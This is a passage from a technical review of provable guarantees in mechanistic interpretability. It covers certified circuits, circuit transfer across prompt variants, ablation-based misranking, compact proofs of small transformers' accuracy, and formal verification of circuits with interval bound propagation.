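Their own experiments give little support to this. When they fed the models random tokens instead of English, the total bound rose to 25 bits for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma, mainly because the loss was higher. The dimension term stayed the same to within 0.01 bits. In another test, they destroyed the features' meaning by shuffling them at random before reconstructing the activations. The reconstruction gap rose to about 6.5 bits for GPT-2 and 8.5 for Gemma, but the dimension term again stayed the same. A complexity measure that has the same value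 for English and noise, and for real and shuffled features, doesn't explain why the model generalizes.

They also report that Gemma needed less calibration text than GPT-2. With only 1,000 calibration sequences, a third of GPT-2's inputs needed a feature outside the pool, and GPT-2's bound rose to 20.1 bits, which is vacuous. Gemma's bound was still informative at 15.4 bits. They conclude that larger models have more compressible representations, but they compared only two models, whose autoencoders differ in size and sit at different layers.

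The paper treats its most useful guarantee as an intermediate step. This guarantee bounds the reconstruction gap, which measures how much the autoencoder changes the model's loss. At 95 percent confidence, the average change is at most about 0.3 bits per token for GPT-2 and 0.6 for Gemma. The bound on the replacement network's faithfulness comes directly from held-out data and does not depend on the dimension.

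### Certified Circuits

A held-out bound applies to one explanation, even if slightly different data would have led to another. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with *randomized smoothing*, a technique that runs an algorithm on many randomly altered copies of its input and takes a vote. It works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the data set independently with probability p.
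2. Run the circuit-finding method on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
4. Keep a component if a statistical test shows that its probability of appearing is above a threshold τ. Reject it if that probability is below 1 − τ, and abstain otherwise.

The final circuit contains only the components that pass the test for inclusion. The certificate covers every data set that someone could produce from the original with at most r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

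r = ⌊ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p ⌋.

The formula comes from comparing random copies of the two data sets. With probability at least p^r, the deletions remove all the edited examples and leave the same data in both copies. The edits can therefore lower a component's probability of appearing by at most 1 − p^r. If that probability was above τ, it stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ. For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1. A component that appears in more than 95 percent of runs will still appear in more than 55 percent after any single edit.

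This argument proves only that the majority vote on each certified component stays the same, although Anani and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the certified decision itself does not change. Suppose the circuit-finding method always selects a certain neuron unless one particular photograph is in the data. Adding that photograph lowers the neuron's probability of appearing from 100 percent to 60 percent. The neuron keeps its majority but falls below the 95 percent threshold, so one edit removes it from the certified circuit.

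Larger values of r require the method to delete more data. In two of three language tasks, Anani and colleagues certify between 42 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts by deleting each prompt with probability 99 percent. Copies then contain one prompt on average, and 37 percent contain none. By the definition of the vote, a component can reach the threshold only if the circuit-finding method also selects it from an empty data set. Larger data sets avoid this problem. With 1,000 images per class instead of 50, vision circuits certified for 59 edits still had higher accuracy than ordinary ones.

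The procedure produces smaller and more consistent circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits matched the 100 percent accuracy of ordinary ones on three tasks with 38 to 75 percent fewer connections. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, they needed 34 percent of the channels to reach their best accuracy, compared with 70 percent for ordinary circuits. Repeating the procedure with different random seeds gave circuits that overlapped by 97 percent on average. Anani and colleagues reused stored calculations to keep the computing time to about 2.4 times that of a single ordinary run.

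None of this certifies faithfulness, and the vision results show that a stable circuit can be very unfaithful to its network. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because they fool standard classifiers. The full ResNet-101 gets 7 percent of them right and the certified circuits get 94 percent right, so the circuits must disagree with the network they are supposed to explain on at least 87 percent of these images. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100 percent.

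### Other kinds of prompt

Rephrasing a task is a bigger change than making a few edits to a data set. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how such changes affect circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and another 200 to test it. The models were GPT-2 Small and two others with 7 and 8 billion weights.

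They measured faithfulness as

( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(G) − m(∅) ),

where m is the model's average preference for the right answer over a wrong one. G is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that fully recovers the network's preference scores 1, and one that recovers none of it scores 0. For each pair of variants, they checked whether each circuit did about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

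| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. The box task accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task, and a transfer can count as failed even if the loss is modest. But some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A held-out bound based on first-object prompts would have been valid but would not have revealed this drop.

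A single score can hide differences between kinds of prompt even when the data set includes every kind. Rai and colleagues also found one circuit for both tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, using equal numbers of addition and box prompts. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found with addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found with boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it probably combined two mechanisms, though its high scores did not show this.

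Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each and finding a separate circuit for each group. This separated the variants well in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer when only the vocabulary changed. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same five words earlier in the text. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed control group, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

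Circuits from different bands differed in structure, but so did circuits from repeated runs on the same band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 percent of their connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6 percent. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits were also useful on other bands. When added to the connections common to all bands, they improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the structural differences do not reflect different mechanisms. Their tests can detect different mechanisms in principle, because they did so in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

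A shared mechanism, however, is not enough for someone relying on a guarantee. In the same 1.4-billion-weight model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1 percent accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. The scoring method mattered even more. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the circuit leaves out, which raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over tests that kept only the selected connections. A bound computed this way would apply to a much larger circuit than the one the researcher proposed.

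### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether, among circuits of equal size, those with better scores also better reproduce the network's answers. They based the score on the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the network's, measured on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the network or, in a task about comparing years, a correct answer. In this second test, they always ablated the rest of the network by resampling, which replaces its activations with those from other prompts.

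A pair is *misranked* if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse in the second test. The table shows results for circuits from four automated discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. The loss is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two circuits of a misranked pair in the second test.

| Discovery method | Misranked, resampling score | Loss | Misranked, score with zeros | Loss |
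|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

With resampling, misranking is common, but the resulting loss is usually small. One point is a single prompt out of 100, so some of these reversals may be noise in the second test. Confirming a two-point difference between two circuits with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 15,000 fresh prompts. The two tests also measure different things, since a small change in probabilities can alter the top answer when two answers are nearly tied, while a larger change may leave it the same.

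These explanations do not account for the worst results, which came from scores computed by replacing the missing activations with zeros. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues took circuits that researchers had found by hand and swapped some of their components for others. On the task of comparing years, the zero-ablation score misranked 53 percent of pairs, slightly worse than chance, with an average loss of 25.5 points. With resampling, the score misranked 4.4 percent of the same pairs, with an average loss of 1.2 points.

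Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the artificial conditions that ablation creates. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the network, so a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements, not because it matches the network's usual computation. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that ranked the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which made success more likely, but counted one only if it also corrected the ranking on the second set of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of missing connections was enough.

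A faithfulness guarantee therefore has to specify the ablation method as well as the inputs and the distance between outputs. Many common scores, including KL divergence and differences in a model's raw output scores, have no fixed upper limit and need adjustment before Hoeffding's inequality can apply. Agreement between the circuit's answer and the network's lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no adjustment. But Geng and colleagues note that even perfect agreement would not prove that a circuit had recovered the network's actual mechanism.

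## Proofs of accuracy built from a mechanistic explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) works out how some small transformers compute their answers, then uses the explanation to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Unlike a held-out test of a circuit, this kind of guarantee is meant to depend on understanding the model. Accuracy can always be proved without an explanation by running the model on every possible input, but that takes an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation should make the proof much shorter without weakening the bound too much.

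### The largest of four numbers

The input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest of them. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5 percent of the total. On average, the models got 99.92 percent of all lists right.

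The model produces its answer at the last position in the list. There, the attention head scores each of the four numbers and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e^score. It then mixes information from the four positions in those proportions. The last number also affects the output through a direct path that bypasses attention.

Standard interpretability methods led to a simple explanation with two steps:

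1. **Attend more to larger numbers.** The score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, almost regardless of the last number in the list. A number therefore gets 3.4 times as much weight as one that is smaller by 1, and about 140 times as much as one that is smaller by 4.
2. **Copy.** Attending to a number raises the output score for that number more than for any other. This fails for numbers up to about 6, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such small numbers.

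The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect. When Gross and colleagues removed the influence of position on the attention scores, average accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points.

### Worst-case ablation

A proof has to hold for whatever the parts of the model outside the explanation actually contribute, but the result of an ordinary ablation applies only to the replacement values it uses. Gross and colleagues therefore use *worst-case ablation* (which they call pessimal ablation). They set those parts to the values that would reduce the model's performance most, within limits computed from the weights.

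If the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 5 over every other answer, and the direct path can reduce that lead by at most 2, the model must answer correctly. If the direct path could reduce the lead by 6, the proof would count the list as an error, even if the direct path actually increased the lead.

Each proof combines a program with a theorem. The program takes a model's weights and returns a number, and the theorem shows that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof. Because the theorem is short and applies to every model, the length of the proof is essentially the number of operations the program performs. This length does not include the time researchers spend finding the explanation.

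### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million lists. It gives the exact accuracy, and Gross and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2^47 operations.

The *cubic* proof uses the division of the model into attention, copying and the direct path, along with a convexity property of attention. For example, among lists with a maximum of 50 and a last number of 17, if the model correctly answers every list whose remaining numbers are 9s or 50s, and every list whose remaining numbers are 23s or 50s, it also correctly answers lists that contain both 9 and 23. The program therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst possible order for them. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers. The proof establishes an accuracy of at least 95.3 percent and takes about 2^25 operations,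 four million times fewer than brute force.

The *sub-cubic* proofs avoid looping over all those combinations by using the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. A number well below the maximum gets so little weight that its exact value hardly matters, so the program can assume the worst case for all such numbers at once. The gap needed is typically between 1 and 5. The program counts any list with a closer runner-up as an error, which rules out about 7 percent of lists for the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely.

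They tried 102 strategies. The table gives average bounds over the 151 models for the main strategies. The third column shows how far the bound falls without an extra trick for limiting errors.

| Strategy | Bound on accuracy | Bound without the trick | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 34.9% | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores approximated | 67.5% | 28.4% | 2^22 |
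| Sub-cubic, direct path approximated | 63.3% | 0.0003% | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, both approximated | 61.0% | 0.0003% | 2^21 |

A bound of 0.0003 percent guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. The proofs in the last three rows of the table bound the differences between entries in the same row of a matrix instead of the size of the entries. Only the differences matter, because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the attention weights nor the answer.

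The approximations do not shorten the proof overall, because the part about copying still requires multiplying out full matrices. Gross and colleagues could not shorten this part, and they did not fully understand how the model copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

The same strategies worked for longer lists, on another 604 models. For lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 percent in under two minutes. Running a model on all of the about 10^36 lists of 20 numbers would take roughly 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

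### The mean+diff trick

The trick that doubles the sub-cubic bound from 34.9 to 70.2 percent applies to a sum of two functions that share a variable. Suppose the right answer's lead is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the program needs the smallest possible lead but has no time to try every combination of x, y and z. It could find the minimum of each function separately and add the two, but that may combine different values of y, which no input can do. The *mean+diff trick* moves the average of f over x, written f̄(y), into the other term:

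min (f + g) ≥ min over y, z of [ f̄(y) + g(y, z) ] + min over x, y of [ f(x, y) − f̄(y) ].

Let y be either A or B, and let x and z each have two possible values:

| | y = A | y = B |
|---|---|---|
| f(x, y) for the two values of x | 10 or 12 | 0 or 4 |
| Average f̄(y) | 11 | 2 |
| g(y, z) for the two values of z | −5 or −4 | 5 or 6 |

The true minimum is 5, since 10 − 5 and 0 + 5 both equal 5. Adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 5 = −5, so the program would count the input as an error. With the trick, the first term is the smaller of 11 − 5 and 2 + 5, which is 6. The second term is −2, since f falls at most 2 below its average. The bound is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, so the program can certify the input.

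If each variable has 64 possible values, the trick needs about 8,000 combinations instead of 262,144. The inequality always holds, but it helps only when f varies little with x. The analyst can use the explanation to identify which variables hardly matter and apply the trick to those.

### More faithful explanations give tighter bounds

The attention scores form a 64 by 64 matrix, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. If attention depended only on the size of the number attended to, all the rows would be the same. A matrix has *rank one* when every row is a multiple of a single row, so it can be described with 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and its *singular values* are the sizes of those pieces. In the trained models, the largest singular value averaged about 7,800 and the next about 13. Their ratio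 was around 620, with a standard deviation of 130 across models.

Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace this matrix with its largest rank-one component and make a worst-case assumption about the remainder. Their bounds were tighter for models whose matrices were closer to rank one, as measured by the ratio. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the bound rose by about 5 percentage points as the ratio rose from 490 to 750. The ratio accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound between models, and for 22 to 42 percent in the experiments with longer lists.

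The correlation is modest and comes from very similar models, but it is still better evidence than the Sparse Semantic Dimension provided, which was the same for real and shuffled features. Among these models, the same proof strategy gave a better guarantee when the explanation matched the model more closely.

Across different strategies the relationship reverses. Those that use more of the explanation have weaker bounds because they skip more of the computation, and each shortcut discards some detail. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by both the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. They also count a proof's *unexplained dimensions*, roughly the numbers it has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force has about 2^30, one for each of 64 output scores on each list. The cubic proof has 2^14, and the sub-cubic proofs have 2^12 or 2^13.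 This measure resembles description length, but it counts numbers instead of bits.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross suggested using proofs to score automated interpretability systems. A system could learn to write neuron labels that merely sound convincing, but it could not fake a short, valid proof of a tight bound.

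### How small errors compound

Gross and colleagues identify compounding errors as the main obstacle to shorter proofs. Suppose a network multiplies three 32 by 32 matrices, and the explanation leaves a remainder in each whose entries are all +0.1 or −0.1, with no apparent pattern. Each entry in the product of the three remainders is a sum of 32 × 32 = 1,024 terms of size 0.001. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and add up to 1.02. If the signs are effectively random, most of the terms cancel and the typical total is about 0.03.

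If the right answer leads by 0.5, the remainders almost certainly don't change the answer, but the proof fails because it has to allow for an error of 1.02. With a fourth matrix, the worst-case error is 3.3 and the typical error is 0.018, so the ratio of worst case to typical grows from 32 to 181.

The attention matrix in the trained models is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the largest one or two rank-one pieces from each and tried several ways to bound the product of the remainders. The table shows the largest possible difference between two entries in the same row for one of the models. The last column converts that difference into the gap between two input numbers that would change attention by the same amount.

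| Method | Largest difference | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some of them, then bound the rest | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Bound row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, takes very little compute. But it gives a gap of 390, far wider than the whole range from 0 to 63, so a proof that used it would be vacuous. With a gap of 14, the proof can't rule out that the model attends more to 36 than to 50. In about 37 percent of lists, every other number either equals the maximum or is more than 14 below it. The strategy that uses this method has an average accuracy bound of 31.6 percent.

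The products of spectral norms in norm-based generalization bounds are too large for the same reason.

The remainders look like noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders' entries with random values from the same distribution, the largest difference was about 1.3, not far below the actual 1.8. They speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't compound. If so, better interpretability would not help, and we would have to settle for a heuristic estimate of the typical error instead of a proof about the worst error.

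### Testing rival explanations of the same network

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs to compare competing explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given two rearrangements x and y, the correct output is x⋆y, the single rearrangement with the same effect as the pair. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The networks' average accuracy was 100 percent.

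Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed a different algorithm in 2024, based on neurons that respond in the same way to whole families of rearrangements, called cosets. Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. In one common type of circuit, the network learns five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each rearrangement shuffles the points in the same way as it shuffles the objects. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

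The score for a candidate answer z then depends only on x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This combination leaves everything in place exactly when z is the right answer. In an idealized network that follows the explanation perfectly, the right answer therefore outscores the others by the same margin on every input, so checking one input is enough for all 14,400. The program runs this check, bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones, and counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this bound.

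| Explanation | Average bound on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (brute force) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | |

The bound averaged 50.4 percent, but it was at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that a different 45 departed from their explanation, for example because neurons for some pairs of points were missing. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7 percent, which accounts for the entire overall average. The failed proofs therefore revealed a gap in the explanation. Looking for the patterns from the two earlier papers would not have revealed this gap, because all 100 networks had those patterns.

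A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but the zeros for the coset explanation are weaker evidence against it, because a vacuous bound may reflect only a clumsy proof. Turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and Wu and colleagues accept that their version may have been needlessly pessimistic. They consider the coset account partly right. Intervention experiments, by contrast, can appear to support a wrong explanation. Stander and colleagues supported the coset account with a series of causal interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network to which the account could not apply.

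### Neurons that compute an integral

The models that find the largest number have no MLP, but MLPs contain many of the nonlinear steps that make networks hard to analyse. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, where counting returns to 0 after 58. Attention gives the two numbers equal, fixed weights, and an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons does the rest of the computation. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs but had confirmed its behaviour only by running it on every input.

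Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[ cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ) ] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos( k(a + b − c) ),

where φ runs from −π to π. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer, and k is one of a few frequencies, each a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The MLP approximates the integral as one approximates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, at a particular value of φ, and its weights determine the rectangle's width.

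Yip and colleagues bounded the approximation error using the fact that the slope of the relevant curve is never more than 2. The height of a rectangle is therefore wrong by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron evaluates the curve. Adding up these errors takes a single pass over the neurons and gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c.

For the main model, the bound on the error was 48 to 70 percent of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. The bound is loose partly because it adds the sizes of all the errors, whereas in the network overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

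Yip and colleagues call any bound below 100 percent non-vacuous, which is lenient, since by their own figures a naive bound already gives 85 percent. They trained 151 models and calculated bounds for the 100 in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. If each frequency in each model counts as one case, the actual error was below 10 percent in 82 percent of cases. The median bound in those cases was 40 percent, less than half the naive one.

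This result limits how far the MLP's output can be from the integral, but it does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole model. The integral is also only part of the mechanism, because for some pairs of inputs it scores the right answer barely higher than the others. The models compensate with a weaker signal at twice the frequency.

### One fixed model and a known distribution

Learning-theory bounds usually rest on a sample from an unknown distribution D, so they hold only at a stated confidence level. Gross and colleagues define D by making every list equally likely, and they can compute the right answer for any list. Their proofs therefore bound one fixed model's accuracy on D with certainty, without using the training data.

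A compact proof, unlike a bound from sampled prompts, needs no wider margin to account for the search for an explanation. The analyst can try a million explanations and keep the one with the highest bound, because all the bounds are true. The untrained networks that scored perfectly under flexible alignment maps can't get inflated bounds. If an untrained network gets 2 percent of lists right, no explanation can produce a bound above 2 percent. Compact proofs can still be vacuous, but only because worst cases add up.

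A simple held-out bound is still tighter on average accuracy. Fresh lists are easy to generate, and a sample of 10,000 with 99.92 percent correct answers supports a bound of 98.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. Every proof shorter than brute force gives a weaker bound. However, a proof works through groups of lists and shows how many in each group the model must get right, so one can reweight the groups to get a bound for a different distribution. A single average from a sample doesn't allow this. But the reweighted bound falls to zero if an adversary sends only lists that the proof could not certify.

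Labelled examples are a poor way to get certainty about every input. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) studies how many are needed to rule out every function in a class except the right one. For some functions, a polynomial number is enough, but adding one attention head and a little extra width to the architecture can make the number exponential. A proof based on the weights avoids this problem because it concerns one network, not every network the architecture allows.

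The proofs also assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Gross and colleagues left this gap to future work. A larger problem for practical use is that nobody can write down the distribution of prompts a language model will receive, or a formula for the right answer to each.

### Toward larger models

When Gross spoke to Filan in March 2025, he was advising projects to make networks easier to prove things about. One approach trains a network further to suppress noise that serves no purpose. This doesn't work for interference from circuits that the network needs for other tasks. Such circuits usually interfere very little, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. But proving this for 10,000 directions means checking about 50 million pairs. Gross suggested replacing the random directions with systematically chosen ones whose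 overlap is easy to bound.

Another project aimed to build proofs from *crosscoders*, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers at once. The proof would list the active features for every token in a data set and calculate the model's loss from the features alone, skipping most of the network. It would then bound how far the features are from the real activations and how much that difference could change the output. Training the crosscoder would not add to the proof's length, which includes only the checking. The proof would cover only the chosen data set, so a claim about new text would still need a held-out bound.

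Worst-case errors also multiply from layer to layer, so they grow exponentially with depth. Slides from a talk on the project, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), list this growth as an open problem, along with noise and the automation of proofs. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reported that compact proofs and the verified circuits in Hadad, Katz and Bassan's *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) were still limited to small models.

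## Formal verification of circuits and replacement networks

Compact proofs require researchers to write a new theorem and program for each kind of model they explain. *Neural network verification* is an older field whose software checks many kinds of network automatically. The user specifies a region of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a photograph, and a property of the output, such as the label "stop sign". The verifier tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the latest report on the field's yearly contest, in which the organizers run every tool on the same hardware. In 2026 two groups applied such verifiers to explanations, one to circuits in image models and the other to replacement networks in language models.

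### Pushing a set of inputs through a network

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Together these limits form a box. A linear layer Wx + b turns a box with centre c and half-widths r into a box with

centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its entries made positive. For a ReLU, the verifier applies the function to the two limits separately. It continues layer by layer, and it has a proof if every point in the final box gives the right label.

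The final box contains every output the region can produce, so the proof is valid, but it also contains points that no input in the region produces. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees. The square becomes a diamond, and the smallest box around the diamond has half-widths of √2. If the next layer rotates the plane back, the true outputs fill the original square again, but the method rotates the whole box and gets half-widths of 2. Each further rotation multiplies the box's width by √2, so after 20 layers the box is about 1,000 times too wide.

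Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*. A random rotation in n dimensions widens the box by a factor of about √(2n/π) per layer. For 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, that factor is about 22. If the input box has half-widths of 1, the box computed after 12 layers has half-widths of more than 10^16, although a box with half-widths of about 22 would contain every output.

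*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) measures the loss of precision as *tightness*, the width of the best possible box divided by the width of the layer-by-layer box. For two linear layers, these boxes have half-widths |W₂W₁|r and |W₂||W₁|r respectively. The layer-by-layer box can be wider because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms with opposite signs from cancelling. Errors compound the same way in compact proofs. In networks with random weights, tightness falls exponentially with depth. In one of the paper's small examples, the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one, but the interval bound allows it to score 0.6 above, so the method can't certify the network even though it is robust.

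Better verifiers use shapes that record how neurons depend on one another. A *zonotope* represents each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. In an example from Krukowski and colleagues, one neuron is 1 + x + 2y and another is 1 − x − 2y + z. Interval arithmetic bounds their sum between −5 and 9. Adding the two expressions directly cancels x and y, leaving 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3.

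A linear layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope, but a ReLU generally does not, so the verifier has to approximate it. If a neuron's input z can be anything from −1 to 1, the verifier can replace ReLU(z) with z/2 + 1/4, which is wrong by at most 1/4, and add a new variable for the error. These error variables accumulate, so the enclosing set still gets looser with depth. A verifier can avoid the error by treating each neuron's on and off states as separate cases, but 50 undecided neurons can produce up to 2^50 cases. The exact problem is NP-hard, so verifiers work under a time limit and sometimes return no answer.

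In transformers, layer normalization stops the growth, but not in a useful way. It rescales each activation vector to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this to bound the width of the set at every layer, regardless of the depth or the size of the input region. Apart from learned scale factors, each coordinate lies within √(d − 1) of zero, where d is the number of coordinates. For d = 768, that is 27.7 standard deviations either way. Every possible input satisfies this limit, so a set that has grown to fill it gives no information about the input region the verifier started from.

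### Circuits that match over a region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to search for circuits in image models. Let G be the network and C the circuit, with everything outside C set to fixed values such as zero. The circuit is *input-robust* on a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Standard verifiers take a single network, but this condition compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. This network outputs both sets of scores, and the verifier bounds the difference between them.

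The search starts with the full network and goes through its components one at a time, from the last layer to the first. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the circuit without it still meets the condition, so the final circuit is proven to meet the condition. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with a check that takes less compute and only measures the difference on the images themselves.

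They found a separate circuit for each batch of three images from the same class. The region consists of three boxes, one around each image, and the radius is the largest allowed change to any pixel. Three of the four models classify handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth steers a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). "Passed" means that the circuit found with little computation met the condition over the whole region.

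| Model | Components | Radius | Tolerance | Size, cheap check | Passed | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

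The faster searches took less than half a second. The verified circuits are only slightly larger, and they all meet the condition because their search accepts only circuits that do.

The low-compute method is a weak baseline, however. It removes components until the tolerance allows no more, so its circuits tend to be just inside the limit, where a tiny change to the image can push them over. A fairer comparison would leave some slack, for example by searching with a tolerance of 1.0 and testing at 2.0, though this would make the circuits larger. On MNIST, a low-compute search with a tolerance of 0.5 kept 19.7 neurons.

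The regions are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004. The MNIST radius of 0.01 then allows each pixel to change by up to two steps, which still covers too many images to test one by one. But the GTSRB radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step, so the region contains no 8-bit image except the original. For 8-bit images, the proof therefore adds nothing to running the circuit once on the original.

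Larger regions need larger circuits. At a radius of 0.05, the verified MNIST circuits kept an average of 28.75 of the 34 neurons, and the search took 28 minutes. For TaxiNet, doubling the radius to 0.01 left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. A circuit that includes nearly the whole network is certain to be faithful but explains very little. Some of the growth may come from the verifier rather than the network, because the search also keeps any component for which the proof fails or runs out of time.

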